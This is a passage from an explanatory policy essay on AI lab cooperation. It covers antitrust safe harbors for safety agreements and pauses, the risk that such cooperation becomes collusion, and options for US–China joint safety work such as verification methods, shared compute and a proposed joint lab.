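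Felstead proposes several safe harbors. Congress could extend the research act to temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and remain open to review. It could also exempt exchanges about serious AI risks, as a 2015 law does for information about cyberattacks. Without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidelines to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. Labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a particular plan. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A refusal to say might leave the labs more worried than before, and even a favorable letter does not bind the department later. Private companies could still sue despite guidelines or letters.

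In 2026, commenters on new federal guidance asked for more clarity. The Mercatus Center, a research center that generally favors free markets, urged the agencies to protect cooperation on standards and safety testing. The International Center for Law & Economics repeated the concern that legal uncertainty may have kept OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's unreleased models in 2025. Its source, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), offers this only as a possible explanation. The labs' wish to protect their secrets could explain just as well why they didn't test unreleased models.

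OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks the labs need no exemption. His view may be closer to Felstead's than it seems, since Felstead also expects most cooperation on safety to survive in court. Lehane's view is convincing for shared tests and incident reports, and the three labs are already working on standards without an exemption. It's less convincing for a binding pause. In its September policy, OpenAI says it will work on standards "with or without government support", but it promises to advocate for international approaches to when development should slow or stop. If governments made these approaches legal requirements, the labs could follow the fourth version and avoid most of the legal risk.

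### When cooperation becomes a cartel

The conditions that help labs keep safety promises could also help them keep prices high, as they do for other colluding firms. A system that shows every lab how much computing its rivals use, or when they will release a model, could serve both purposes. A pause might also protect the leaders' profits, because they could keep selling their current models without worrying that a rival would soon release a better one.

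Askell and colleagues distinguish between failures to cooperate that benefit customers, such as price wars, and those in which companies save money at other people's expense, as when a lab spends less on safety. Labs can therefore agree on minimum safeguards while competing on everything else, but they will be tempted to describe other agreements as safety measures too.

The labs are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Tech Policy Press describes how a few companies supply them with money, chips and cloud computing. These companies often gain influence through partial ownership or computing contracts, which merger law was not designed to cover. For example, Britain's competition regulator found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not count as a merger. More cooperation among the labs would add to these ties.

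Some designs reduce the danger. A neutral organization could collect sensitive information and send the labs only the warning they need, leaving out the model's price and release date. Outsiders could attend meetings and publish the standards, and smaller companies could have a vote. Felstead describes a draft exemption that would give the labs some protection but still let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

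### American and Chinese labs

For American and Chinese labs, suspicion between their governments is a bigger obstacle than American competition law. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to preserve its lead in AI, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of taking the outputs of American models. American labs also have less direct contact with Chinese labs than with each other, although the two countries' scientists still work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017, American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, though most had no foreign co-author.

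Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways that joint safety research could go wrong. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a partner the chance to cause harm. They then compare four kinds of research:

- **Verification methods** look relatively suitable. A way to measure computing use does not make a model more capable. Designing it might reveal details of a country's chips, however, and a partner could secretly build in a flaw that later let it fake compliance. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.
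- **Shared protocols**, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also relatively suitable because they mostly record what both sides already know.
- **Shared infrastructure** is riskier, since a partner could use computers meant for safety research to develop dangerous systems.
- **Evaluations** can reveal how to improve a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers see what it can do, but it also makes the model better at many tasks.

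These are the judgments of researchers in the field, not results from joint projects, and they predate much of the dispute over distillation. They fit the history fairly well. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because the designs were useful to both countries and revealed little about the weapons. In 1988 the two rivals measured nuclear explosions together, which let them work on verification before they had settled their wider disputes. Joint work on verification would not commit either country to admitting inspectors.

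Some people in both China and the West are interested in cooperating. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by one person from China and one from the University of Cambridge, calls for countries to coordinate safety tests, verification and incident reporting. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it studied had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax but no leading American lab, and the report does not represent the position of any company involved. Contributing is only weak evidence that the companies would cooperate, because it did not require any of them to let outsiders into a data center or disclose an accident.

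Goldstein and Salib have a much more ambitious proposal, that the United States and China should merge two leading labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their AI investments into the joint lab. It would produce one basic model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without enough chips.

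Goldstein and Salib argue that the leading country could end the race by giving its best model to the other, because a model costs almost nothing to copy. But neither country could easily trust the other's promise to do this, since the leader might secretly keep a better model. If they jointly owned the best lab in the world, each would know it had access to the most advanced models. Goldstein and Salib think this would work better than a ban, because both countries want the medical, scientific and economic benefits of AI.

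Even with a joint lab, either country could secretly build a better model elsewhere, so the other would still need to inspect its data centers. The plan would also require the United States to give up the advantage in computing power that its export controls are meant to protect. A joint project can also fall behind. Bucknall and colleagues mention ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together. It is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it. ITER could still produce useful science if it finished late, but a joint AI lab that fell behind would no longer assure either country that it had the best models.

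A shared computing center for safety research would be easier to start. Bucknall and colleagues note that it could also be a place to try out methods for measuring computing use. The partners would still have to guard against misuse, but the center would not need to be the best in the world. They could begin with a small cluster of older chips and publicly available models, and test whether each side could detect a training run that the other was trying to hide.
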